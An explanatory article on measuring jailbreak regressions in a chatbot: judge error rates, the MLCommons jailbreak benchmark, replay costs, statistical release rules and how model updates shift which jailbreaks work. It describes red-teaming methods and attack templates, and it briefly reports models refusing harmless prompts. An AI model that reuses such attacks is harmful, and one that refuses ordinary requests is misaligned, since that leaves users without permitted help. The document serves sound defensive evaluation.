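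Judges can disagree widely about the same answers. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight published judging methods on 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, after removing obvious refusals. Human labelers judged about 22% of the answers to be successful jailbreaks. The reported error figures imply that one method, StrongREJECT, flagged about 8% and another, JailbreakRadar, about 92%. Switching from StrongREJECT to JailbreakRadar would therefore raise a team's measured attack success rate more than tenfold on these same answers.

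Accuracy is a poor guide when choosing between judges. One of the eight methods flagged nothing and was still right 77.9% of the time, because most of the attacks had failed. Huang and colleagues built a judge that reached 97.3%, but they counted an attack as successful only if the model fully answered the harmful question, and they labelled the test answers by the same rule. A support chatbot that reveals half of a customer's address has given an incomplete answer but still broken the company's policy, so the company needs to test its judge on answers labelled under that policy.

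### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, released in October 2026, shows how these choices work in a large public test. MLCommons, a nonprofit industry association, also publishes AILuminate, a safety benchmark of harmful requests without jailbreaks.

The researchers sent about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts to 12 systems. They kept prompts that drew an unsafe answer from at least two systems, and favoured those that most systems handled safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 of the top 75 prompts in each of 11 harm categories, which made 264 seed prompts. The researchers applied twelve known types of jailbreak to these seeds, but left one type out of the results because the judge could not assess it reliably.

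They had selected ten open-weight systems. Shortly afterwards, the hosting company Together AI changed its catalogue and two of them could not complete the test. The remaining eight answered both the plain seeds and the jailbroken versions, without any conversation history. The main measure is

Resilience Gap = NVR(plain) − NVR(attack)

where NVR is the non-violating response rate, the share of answers that the judge considers safe. (MLCommons calls the plain condition the "baseline", which here means an earlier replay.) The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the gap was 88.92% − 81.35% = 7.57 percentage points.

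The gap varied widely around this average, both by model size and by type of harm. The three systems with up to 31 billion parameters had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies a mean close to zero for the five larger ones. The gap was largest for violent crime, where the rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. The 1.56% is only 3 of 192 answers, since eight systems each answered 24 plain prompts. For sexual content, the rate fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

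Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused them, perhaps because of their form alone. They may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their answers. MLCommons could not tell which explanation was right. Reading a sample of the transcripts would help, since a refusal, a confused reply and a disguised harmful answer look different.

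The choice of seeds might also have made the gap smaller. Prompts were selected partly because the benchmark's judge labelled at least two of their answers unsafe, and the judge often labels safe answers as unsafe. The selection could therefore have favoured plain prompts whose safe answers the judge mislabels, which would raise the unsafe rate in the plain condition.

MLCommons had reported a much larger gap, 19.81 points, for version 0.5 in October 2025. Goel and colleagues tested 39 systems with 1,200 seed prompts in that version, and 35 received a lower grade under attack. The systems, seeds, attacks and judge all changed between versions, so the fall from 19.81 to 7.57 does not show that models became safer. The mix of systems alone could matter a great deal, since the smaller systems in v1.0 had a 21-point gap, close to the old average. The mix of attacks could too, because adding more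 weak attacks would shrink the gap without any change to the models. In v1.0, the most effective category drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while four others drew them 12.0% to 14.9% of the time.

### How judge errors hide a change

MLCommons measured its judge against human labels. The v1.0 judge missed 16.4% of violating answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With errors like these, the measured rate is

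measured rate = true rate × (1 − share missed) + (1 − true rate) × share wrongly flagged

If 5% of a chatbot's answers are true violations, the judge flags 0.05 × 0.836 + 0.95 × 0.379 = 40.2% of them all. If the true rate doubles to 10%, it flags 42.5%. With 400 answers, the number of flags rises from about 161 to 170, so a doubling of the violation rate looks like a small fluctuation. Only about 17 of the original 161 flags are real violations.

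The same calculation works for the five candidate judges that Goel and colleagues considered for version 0.5. They measured the judges' errors on 921 labelled items and chose candidate 1.

| Judge | Violations missed | Safe answers flagged | Reading at a true 5% | Reading at a true 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0.5 candidate 1 | 17.1% | 29.7% | 32.4% | 35.0% |
| v0.5 candidate 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
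| v0.5 candidate 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 77.2% |
| v0.5 candidate 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 15.3% | 17.8% |
| v0.5 candidate 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 20.4% | 22.7% |
| v1.0 judge | 16.4% | 37.9% | 40.2% | 42.5% |

MLCommons accepted many false alarms to miss fewer violations. This works for a company whose staff read every flagged answer, because they can correct false alarms but will never see missed violations. It works much less well for a company that only counts flagged answers, because most flags are false alarms when true violations are rare. In its v0.5 FAQ, MLCommons calls the judge's error rates "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

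MLCommons also grades each system by dividing its rate of unsafe answers by that of a reference system, partly to reduce the effect of judge error. This helps only to a limited extent. A system with a true rate of 10% has twice the rate of a reference system at 5%, which should earn the grade "Fair". With the v1.0 judge's errors, the measured rates become 42.5% and 40.2%, so the ratio falls to about 1.06 and the grade becomes "Good".

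But the published error rates cannot apply unchanged to the full v1.0 run. A judge that wrongly flags 37.9% of safe answers would produce a rate of at least 37.9% for any system, but the measured rate under attack was 18.65%, so solving the formula for the true rate gives an impossible −42%. The error rates come from a calibration set of 859 answers to jailbroken versions of 15 other prompts, and the full run probably contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The worked example shows how such errors can hide a change, but the size of the errors in the benchmark's own results is unknown.

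The human labels are uncertain too. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers, and one person labelled the rest. The nine agreed well on the final verdict (a reliability score of 0.88), but less well on enablement (0.63) and legitimization (0.54).

A company should therefore estimate its judge's errors on answers from its own chatbot. Suppose the judge flags 60 of 400 answers. Staff read all 60 and find 15 real violations. They then read a random 100 of the 340 unflagged answers and find one more, which suggests that the judge missed about three in total. Adding these to the 15 gives an estimate of 18 violations. This is rough because it depends on a single missed case, but it is much closer to the truth than 60.

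### Changing the judge

Changing the judge makes new results incomparable with the baseline, even if the new judge is better. If a company scored last year's replay with candidate 4 and this year's with candidate 1, and the true violation rate was 5% both times, the reported rate would rise from 15.3% to 32.4%. The judge can also change without the company choosing to change it, if it is a hosted model that the provider updates or retires.

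The remedy is to rescore the stored transcripts of both runs with the same judge. This works even after the provider has retired the old model, because the chatbot does not have to answer again. The engineer should keep the old scores alongside the new ones, since an auditor may ask why a published figure changed. Without transcripts, the company would have to rerun the old configuration, which may no longer exist.

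Rescoring removes the difference between the judges but leaves the new judge's own errors, which may differ between the two runs. MLCommons warns that errors may vary with the length and format of the answers, and a new model could well write longer answers than the old one. Staff should therefore check a sample from each run and compare how often the judge is wrong.

The company can detect changes in the judge itself by keeping a small set of answers with known labels and scoring it at every replay. Goel and colleagues suggest keeping such a set of difficult cases and requiring the judge's verdicts on it to be stable before each release. They also suggest using a judge from a different provider than the system under test, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots.

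### What a replay costs

The cost of collecting the answers is

number of prompts × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose the company sends its 400 prompts ten times each. The system prompt and the jailbreak together take 1,500 tokens, and an average answer takes 500. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. Each request then costs 4 cents, and all 4,000 cost $160. On GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the same family, they would cost $1.60. A model that reasons at length before answering costs more, because providers usually charge for the reasoning as output. If reasoning brings the output to 3,000 tokens per answer, the Astra bill rises to $660.

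Judging is cheaper. If GPT-6 Sol reads 1,500 tokens and writes 200 for each answer, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the 4,000 verdicts cost $20. The verdicts aren't urgent, so the company could use slower batch processing, which some providers discount. Anthropic, for example, halves its price for Claude Mythos 5.1 in batches. The whole replay on Astra, with 500-token answers, costs about $180 at standard prices.

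Human review costs more than the tokens. If the judge flags 10% of the answers and a reviewer spends one minute on each, the review takes almost seven hours and costs about $670 at an assumed $100 an hour. If it flags 40%, as in the worked example, the review takes 27 hours and costs about $2,700, so paying for a better judge can easily save money.

Expert testing costs more when the system is harder to break. FAR.AI, a research organisation, treats that cost as a measure of security. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models to find out what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For the support chatbot, one expert working a 40-hour week at the same assumed rate would cost $4,000, as much as 22 replays, not counting the cost of reading the answers. Unlike a replay, though,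 the expert might find new jailbreaks.

At $180 each, replays are affordable enough to run between releases as well. *AI Assurance* recommends continuous regression tests because quiet changes by a provider cause no error messages. In its example, a travel assistant stops following an instruction to recommend non-stop flights first, and nobody notices for weeks. Weekly replays would cost about $9,400 a year, plus reading time. If the provider returns token probabilities, the company could instead use the hourly check by Chauvin and colleagues, which they estimate costs $0.14 a year, and run an extra replay whenever the check detects a change. The company would still need an occasional scheduled replay to catch changes in the provider's safety classifiers.

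## Deciding whether a change made the system worse

The chatbot gave 12 violating answers on its old model and 20 on its new one. Part of that rise could be chance, because two replays of an unchanged chatbot also differ. The model generates text partly at random, the provider's servers add small numerical differences, and the judge may label the same answer differently each time.

Chance affects individual prompts more than it affects the totals. Suppose 360 of the 400 stored prompts never work, and the other 40 each work 30% of the time. A replay then produces 12 violations on average. If the same chatbot is replayed twice, each of those 40 prompts has a 42% chance of changing its result (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so about 17 prompts change. About 8 of those changes look like regressions, even though the chatbot is the same. The difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of about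 4.

### How often sampling flips a safety decision

Larsen (2025) measured this instability in *The Instability of Safety* by sending 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests had answers with different labels.

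Some of those flips come from mixing temperatures. With the temperature fixed at zero, 5–12% of requests changed label across the five seeds, and at 1.0, 13–24% did. The three-way labels also add flips. When Larsen merged partial help with refusal, the average share of unstable requests across all 20 settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Merging it with compliance instead lowered the share to 17.8%. The judge also caused some flips by sometimes giving different labels to identical answers.

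These rates depend heavily on the mix of prompts. Results were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text and hardly varied for the 15 requests about self-harm. The percentages may not apply to larger models or to a jailbreak corpus, since Larsen used requests without jailbreaks. A company can find its own rate by replaying the old configuration twice.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, which raised the match to about 95%. But the majority label is a poor target for jailbreak testing, because a prompt that works 10% of the time is still labeled "refusal". A single refusal matches that label but misses the failure. Such a prompt produces no violation in k attempts with probability 0.9ᵏ, which is 90% for one attempt, 59% for five and 12% for twenty.

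*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) collected 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests and reported much higher success rates than with single answers, even though it added no jailbreak. A company that counts a prompt as successful if any attempt succeeds must use the same number of attempts in every replay. A prompt that succeeds on 1% of attempts will be counted as successful in 18% of replays with 20 attempts and in 63% of replays with 100.

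### McNemar's exact test

To tell a real change from chance, the engineer can compare the two replays prompt by prompt. In the original example, the new model fixed 7 old failures and failed on 15 prompts that the old model had withstood. If it had instead fixed 3 and failed on 11 new ones, the totals would still be 12 failures for the old model and 20 for the new one.

| | New model passes | New model fails |
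|---|---|---|
| Old model passed | 377 | 11 |
| Old model failed | 3 | 9 |

A test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947 uses only the 14 prompts whose result changed. If the new model is no worse, each of those prompts was as likely to be a repair as a new failure, like a fair coin toss. The probability of 11 or more new failures among the 14 is

(364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 470 / 16,384 ≈ 0.029

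This is the one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if the change did no harm. The two-sided value, which also counts equally large improvements, is 0.057. An unpaired test, which treats the replays as two separate samples of 400, gives a two-sided value of about 0.15.

The original split of 7 repairs and 15 new failures gives a one-sided p-value of 0.067. The net rise is still 8, but a rise of that size is more likely to happen by chance when there are more changes in both directions.

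Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend the exact one-sided version for detecting degraded models, since the engineer only wants to know whether the model got worse. The engineer has to choose it before seeing the results. Here the usual 5% threshold lies between the one-sided and two-sided p-values, so choosing afterwards would let the engineer decide whether the result counts as significant.

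Pairing helps because a prompt that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the next, and comparing the two versions' results on the same prompt removes that shared difficulty. In the example with 14 changes, an unpaired comparison would need about 2.2 times as many prompts for the same precision. With 22 changes, it would need 1.4 times as many. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a median ratio of 2.15 in 40 comparisons between open models on public benchmarks.

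The coin-toss argument works for a hand-picked corpus because, if a prompt's chance of working is the same on both models, "pass, then fail" is as likely as "fail, then pass", however the prompt was chosen. But the prompts' results do have to vary independently. If 9 of the 11 new failures use the same jailbreak template, they may all have one cause, which would make the p-value of 0.029 too small. When Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject, the number of questions needed to tell one pair of models apart rose from 432 to 13,621.

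A p-value above 5% does not show that the new model is safe, because the test often misses real changes. Under an approximation that Kübler and colleagues give, the probability of detecting a rise of δ is

Φ(δ√(N/f) − 1.645)

where N is the number of prompts, f is the share whose result changes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 400 prompts and f at 3.5%, as in the example, the test detects a true rise of 2 percentage points about 69% of the time. It detects a rise of 1 point only 28% of the time.

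### Several answers per prompt

Repeating each prompt makes the comparison more sensitive. McNemar's test requires a single pass or fail per prompt, so with ten answers per prompt, the engineer instead calculates each prompt's failure rate before and after the change and analyzes the 400 differences. Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test for scores of this kind. A computer randomly swaps the old and new rates within each prompt and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions that show a rise at least as large as the real one.

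In the example with 40 unstable prompts, sampling ten answers per prompt reduces the standard deviation of the difference between two replays of an unchanged system from about 4 violations to 1.3. A rise in the average from 12 violations to 20 would then be very hard to attribute to chance.

Repeats reduce the noise from random answers, but they add no new attacks. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, draws a similar distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). As the news site ExecutiveGov summarises it, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, while "generalized accuracy" is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. If the company collects ten answers per prompt, it learns more about how its system handles its 400 jailbreaks, but almost nothing more about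 how it handles jailbreaks in general.

### What zero failures supports

Suppose a later version passes all 400 prompts. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 400 trials, the bound is about 0.75%, so a perfect result is still compatible with one successful jailbreak in every 134 attempts.

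This bound applies to attacks in general only if the 400 prompts are independent draws from the population of attacks the corpus is supposed to represent. They aren't, because the company chose prompts that had worked before, removed duplicates and balanced the categories. Attackers also don't pick their prompts at random from that population. The company therefore cannot tell customers that fewer than 0.75% of jailbreaks work.

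A clean replay of the 400 prompts can support a narrower claim about the corpus itself. If the answers vary independently, the average failure rate across these prompts is probably below 0.75%, so another replay should produce no more than about 3 violations on average. Ten clean answers per prompt would lower this bound to about 0.075%. The bound for any one prompt would be much looser, because a prompt that passes ten times out of ten could still fail up to 26% of the time.

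### Three kinds of release rule

To decide whether to release a product, the company needs not only a p-value but also a rule, fixed in advance, that reflects how much harm it will accept and how often it can tolerate holding back a good version.

The strictest rule is to allow no new failures. Applied to the whole corpus with one answer per prompt, it would block an unchanged chatbot with 40 unstable prompts more than 99.9% of the time. It makes more sense for a short list of critical prompts, such as those that once exposed customer records. If the company sends 20 such prompts 20 times each, and every answer has a 0.1% chance of a violation both before and after the change, the rule still blocks the release 33% of the time. Those false alarms are worth investigating because each one is a real leak, even if the new model didn't cause it. The rule can also miss a regression. If a single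 critical prompt starts working 10% of the time, it will produce no violations in 20 attempts in 12% of replays.

For the rest of the corpus, the company can tolerate a small rise. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare three ways to apply such a margin. In terms of violations, let R be the measured rise, s its standard error and m the margin. At the 5% level, the company releases the new version if

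- point estimate: R ≤ m
- no detected harm: R − 1.645s ≤ m
- non-inferiority: R + 1.645s ≤ m

In the example with 3 repairs and 11 new failures, R is 2 percentage points and s is about 0.93. With a margin of 1 point, the no-detected-harm rule allows the new model's release because the lower bound, 0.5, is below the margin, even though the measured rise is twice the margin. The non-inferiority rule blocks the release because the upper bound, 3.5, is above the margin.

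More noise makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass, so a company could get more releases approved by testing less. Under the non-inferiority rule, noise makes approval harder because the company has to collect enough evidence to show that any rise is tolerable.

The following table gives approximate error rates for the chatbot with 40 unstable prompts when it answers each prompt once or ten times. In the worse version, those prompts work 50% of the time instead of 30%, which raises the average from 12 violations per replay to 20.

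| Rule | Unchanged version blocked, 1 answer | Unchanged version blocked, 10 answers | Worse version released, 1 answer | Worse version released, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if the measured rise exceeds 1 point | 14% | under 1% | 21% | under 1% |
| Block if the rise is significantly above zero | 3% | 5% | 51% | under 1% |
| Block if the rise is significantly above 1 point (no detected harm) | under 1% | under 1% | 79% | 23% |
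| Block unless the rise is significantly below 1 point (non-inferiority) | 75% | 7% | under 1% | under 1% |

With one answer per prompt, every rule often either blocks harmless updates or releases worse versions. Non-inferiority is the safest, but it blocks three-quarters of harmless updates, and a team under pressure would soon abandon it. With ten answers per prompt, it blocks only 7%. The simple rule on the first line also does well with ten answers, but only because the worse version is well beyond the margin. If the true rise were barely above 1 point, that rule would release the new version almost half the time.

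Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated that kind of borderline case, in which one category was slightly beyond its margin and 31 had improved, with 512 test cases per category. The point-estimate rule let the harmful update through in 41% of trials, the no-detected-harm rule in 99.7% and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%. When they tried the non-inferiority rule on small image classifiers with 35 to 37 test images per class, it rejected every update, including some that had improved average accuracy. They have not shown that companies can certify language-model upgrades on a realistic budget.

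A rule also loses its protection if the company keeps trying versions until one passes. In another of their simulations, which applied the same test to 100 harmful candidates, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. An engineer who rewords the system prompt after each failed replay and tries again faces the same problem on a smaller scale. With five harmful versions and a 5% error rate for each, the chance that at least one passes is up to 23%. Zhang, Wu and Qian suggest searching for a good version on separate development data, testing one final candidate on fresh data, and keeping the old model if the candidate fails. A fixed corpus cannot supply fresh prompts for each attempt, so held-out prompts are useful. Generating new answers to the same prompts at least removes the effect of luck in the earlier run.

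Margins can also add up. If six releases each raise the violation rate by the permitted 1 percentage point, the rate climbs from 3% to 9% without any release breaking the rule. Comparing every release with a fixed reference version, as well as with its predecessor, prevents this drift.

### Limits for each category

An overall margin can hide a serious rise in one type of harm. If violations involving customer data rise from 0 to 6 while those involving rude language fall from 10 to 4, the total stays the same. A company can guard against this by setting a separate limit for each category, but having fewer prompts in each category and testing repeatedly make these limits less reliable.

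Suppose the 400 prompts fall into eight categories of 50. If the company tests each category for harm at the 5% level, an unchanged chatbot can set off at least one false alarm up to 34% of the time. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) sent each prompt only once, used McNemar's test for 45 pairwise comparisons of guardrail models, and lowered the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0011.

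The correction reduces false alarms but also makes the test miss more regressions. With one answer per prompt and no repairs, a category of 50 prompts needs at least 5 new failures to reach the 5% significance level. After correction for eight categories, it needs 8, which is a rise of 16 percentage points in the category's failure rate. A category that tests for leaks of customer data could therefore have 7 new failures without being flagged, which few companies would accept.

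Kübler and colleagues offer two other tests for this problem. Their "max drop" test takes the category with the most significant decline and compares it with the largest decline that chance would produce across all categories. It works best when only one category has worsened. Fisher's method combines the p-values from all categories and works reasonably well whether the damage is concentrated or spread out. If the damage is spread evenly, pooling all prompts in one McNemar test is the most sensitive.

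Under non-inferiority, the company needs no Bonferroni correction because it releases the new version only if every category passes. A harmful version would have to pass the test in the category where it is harmful, and the probability of that is at most 5%, however many other categories there are. Under a no-detected-harm rule, the correction makes harmful releases more likely because the stricter threshold makes harm harder to detect. In the simulations by Zhang, Wu and Qian, the rate of harmful releases rose from 92.7% with one category to 99.7% with 32.

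Testing each category for non-inferiority also gives a good version more chances to fail. If it passes each of eight independent categories 93% of the time, it passes all eight only 56% of the time. A reasonable compromise for the support chatbot would be strict limits with many repeats for the two or three most harmful categories, and one pooled margin for the rest.

Picking out individual regressions is another case of multiple testing. To find out which of the 11 newly broken prompts the new model handles worse, the engineer can collect 20 fresh answers to each from both models. If a prompt fails 0 times on the old model and 7 times on the new one, the one-sided p-value is about 0.004, which is still significant after correcting for 11 tests. A result of 0 against 3 would be inconclusive. If the harm is serious, such as leaking three customers' records, the engineer should fix the problem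 whether or not the old model would have leaked them too.

### Spending repeats where they matter

Sending every prompt the same number of times wastes queries on prompts where the system's behaviour is already clear. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the results so far to choose the next prompt.

The method gives each prompt an unknown refusal probability θ and describes the uncertainty about θ with a beta distribution, a standard curve for probabilities. A curve that starts as Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + r, β + n − r) after r refusals in n answers, and it narrows as answers accumulate. The tester picks a threshold, such as a refusal rate of 80%, and wants to know how many prompts exceed it. If γ is the current probability that a prompt's θ is below the threshold, the uncertainty about that count is the sum of γ(1 − γ)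 over all prompts. The program sends the prompt with the largest expected reduction in this sum, updates that prompt's curve and repeats the process.

For example, if the system refuses a prompt 20 times out of 20, the refusal rate for that prompt is almost certainly above an 80% threshold, so another answer would add little. With 16 refusals out of 20, the true rate could be on either side of the threshold, and the program would probably send the prompt again.

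Kher and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. With a threshold of 95%, it needed no fewer answers than sending each request equally often, because nearly all the requests had refusal rates above the threshold and confirming such a high rate takes many answers per request. At thresholds from 50% to 80%, the method quickly classified the requests that the model almost always refused and sent the few uncertain ones more often. It then needed 54–84% fewer answers to match the accuracy of 50 answers per request.

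Based on the repeated answers, there was also a 90% probability that GPT-4o mini refused at least one of the harmful requests less than 2% of the time. A single run would have recorded this as one failure, the same as for a request that the model usually refused but happened to answer that time.

To compare two versions, the program should send each chosen prompt to both. If it chose prompts separately for each version, part of the measured difference could come from unequal numbers of answers. Kher and colleagues simulated a rule that chooses prompts for both versions together, using 50 prompts and a limit of 25 answers per version. The rule picked the better version 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal allocation. With 50 answers per version, the figures were 99% and 94%.

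A company that wants its chatbot to withstand every stored jailbreak at least 95% of the time is in the situation where the method saved nothing. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes 59 clean answers in a row for one prompt, or 23,600 answers for the whole corpus. At the earlier price of about 4.5 cents per answer and verdict, the test costs roughly $1,060, which is affordable for a major change of model. The savings matter more when each test is expensive, such as when an agent takes many steps or a person has to read every answer.

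A simpler way to save compute is to remove items whose results never change. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 exam questions and found that its answers to 5,604 were either always right or always wrong. Removing those questions almost halved the test and kept 86% of the changes that later appeared in a compressed version of the model. For jailbreaks, the missing 14% could include prompts that now work for the first time, so it is safer to send every prompt a few times and use the remaining runs on those that fail at least once.

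## What replays show after a change of model, system prompt or guardrail

Replacing the model can change the answer to every prompt in the corpus. How much the answers change depends partly on how the provider built the new model. Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A new version may use the old base model with new post-training, or it may use a new base model, and customers often don't know which.

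### A new base model

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how changing the base model affects the results of a fixed set of jailbreaks. They started with 75 one-billion-parameter base models, three pretrained on each of 25 collections of text. The three models in each group differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text. Each base model received the same safety training twice, with only the order of the examples changed. The resulting 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, and a judge counted how often they failed to refuse.

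Chang and colleagues compared the models in pairs, prompt by prompt, and corrected the correlations for random variation in the answers. In the table below, a prompt "reliably" breaks a model if it works at least nine times in ten. An attack template is a reusable wording into which a tester inserts different harmful requests. The last column shows how often a template that succeeded more often than another on one model, by 10 to 20 percentage points, succeeded less often on the second model.

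| What the two models share | Correlation of per-prompt results | Chance that a prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other | Template leads that reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Training text only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Most of the drop came with the new pretraining run, and also changing the training text added little. The best of 91 templates stayed the best in 67% of pairs that shared a run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared only the text. Even repeating a run with the same seed did not reproduce the old pattern. When Chang and colleagues did this twice for one base model, the average correlation was only 0.844, apparently because tiny numerical differences built up during training.

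The training text explained about 49% of the variation in overall failure rate between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety examples, although the margins of error are wide. Two models with the same attack success rate can still fail on different prompts.

An old corpus still measures a new base model reasonably well, so a company that changes models has no reason to discard it. The 10% of prompts that most often broke one model broke a second model, from another training run on the same text, 93% as often. A prompt worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on the other in only about 2 of every 1,000 comparisons.

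However, the missing 7% creates a small bias in favour of the new model. If a company picked its prompts because they broke the old model, an equally vulnerable new model that should give 20 violating answers would give about 19. Recording the baseline in a fresh run does not remove this bias, because it comes from choosing prompts that match the old model's weak points, not from chance variation in the answers.

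The larger problem is that a corpus made up only of prompts that reliably broke the old model would miss those that reliably break only the new one. The 60.9% in the table also applies from the second model to the first, so about 39% of the prompts that reliably broke the second had not reliably broken the first. Among models that shared a pretraining run, the figure was 25%, partly because of random variation around the nine-in-ten cut-off. The new pretraining run therefore accounts for roughly 14 of the 39 points.

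Only 0.4% of the prompts reliably broke all 150 models, so testers could not rely on a core of universal jailbreaks either. Prompts that looked useless on one model often worked on another. About 14% of the prompts worked at most one time in ten on both copies of a given pretraining run, but only 6% worked that rarely on all six models trained on the same text. This is a good reason to rerun the archive of retired prompts when the base model may have changed.

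For the support chatbot, the engineer could replay the existing 400 prompts for comparison, then send 2,000 others from the archive and public collections to the new model alone. At the earlier price of about 4.5 cents per answer and verdict, getting and judging one answer to each of the 2,000 would cost about $90. The engineer would then add the prompts that jailbreak the new model to the next version of the corpus. This helps the corpus detect later regressions in that model, though it still finds only jailbreaks that somebody has already written.

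The benign controls need the same treatment. On harmless prompts, the correlation was 0.987 for models that shared a pretraining run and 0.867 for models that shared only the text. The pretraining run explained about 72% of the variation in how often models refused harmless prompts. A new base model may refuse ordinary questions that its predecessor answered, and the company's old controls may not include those questions.

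### New safety training on the same base

A provider can also keep the base model and change the safety data used in post-training. To test this, Chang and colleagues replaced 110,800 safety examples, about 13% of the data in the first stage of post-training, with the same number from other public collections. Models from the same pretraining run then correlated at only 0.558 with their earlier versions, lower than the 0.811 for a new pretraining run with unchanged safety data. The near-perfect agreement of 0.984 therefore holds only while the safety data stays the same.

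The effect differed greatly between corpora. The correlation between the old and new versions was 0.390 on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, and 0.821 on the 1,212 human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench. This is probably because the discarded safety examples included WildJailbreak's training prompts. Chang and colleagues had removed test prompts that overlapped with the training data, but the old versions had still been trained on prompts of the same style.

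Results from a corpus taken from one public collection could change a lot or very little after an update, depending on whether the provider trained on that collection, which customers seldom know. Mixing sources and reporting a separate result for each would at least show when the results for one source differ from the rest.

The change in safety data also lowered the average failure rate from 49% to 25%, although Chang and colleagues had predicted an increase. People who build models can evidently misjudge even the direction of such a change, so a customer should not rely on a provider's description of an update. This part of the study is small, though, as it centres on three base models and tests only one alternative set of safety data.

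The study has two larger limits. First, its models are tiny by commercial standards, because the study needed several complete pretraining runs on the same text, which are very expensive for larger models. The gap between shared and separate runs also appeared in models with 150 and 300 million parameters, but nobody has shown that it persists in models a thousand times larger. Second, the judge was weak. It put the average failure rate at 52.8%, but a hand-checked sample lowered the estimate to 27.8%. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models and still found a gap of 0.156, compared with the judge's 0.203 on the same answers. The direction of the gap therefore seems sound, but its exact size is less certain.

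The pattern of failures on a company's 400 prompts is unlikely to settle whether the base model has changed, because a commercial update usually brings new safety training and guardrails hide many of the model's answers. When the safety data stayed the same, the pattern of failures on the full prompt set identified the right pretraining run among 75 every time, and 50 random prompts were enough 98% of the time. After the safety data changed, the full set still identified all 12 models tested, but by thin margins, and 50 prompts were enough only 14% of the time.

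### Whether newer versions are safer

Studies of real model upgrades go back to 2023, and their results conflict. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) compared successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen models, and a later revision added GPT-4o and Qwen3. The study used three programs that write jailbreaks automatically: GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP. The table gives the share of requests that four versions of GPT-4 refused.

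| GPT-4 version | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Plain harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 20.6% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 53.7% |
| November 2023 | 33.8% | 55.0% | 69.4% | 91.2% |
| January 2024 | 53.7% | 68.1% | 78.7% | 85.0% |
| April 2024 | 13.7% | 63.4% | 71.9% | 69.4% |

Resistance to all three programs improved twice. The April 2024 version then lost all of the gains against GPTFuzz but only 5 to 7 points against the other two. Average resistance fell from 67% to 50%, still above the 44% of June 2023. A company that moved directly from the first version to the last would have seen a better average, and would have needed separate results for each type of attack to see that resistance to GPTFuzz had worsened.

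The comparison may not be a strict replay. Liu and colleagues describe generating prompts on separate surrogate models, but PAIR and TAP normally revise their prompts in response to the tested model's answers. Different model versions may therefore have received different prompts, and the table would then partly measure how well PAIR and TAP adapted.

The results for GPT-3.5 show why a replay should also include harmless tasks. The November 2023 version refused 56% of GPTFuzz requests, up from 14%. But its accuracy on a standard test of classifying sentences as positive or negative was 19%, compared with 87% and 74% for the other two versions, and it often ignored the required answer format. Judged on a jailbreak corpus alone, this upgrade would have looked like an improvement, but it would have broken any product that relied on formatted answers.

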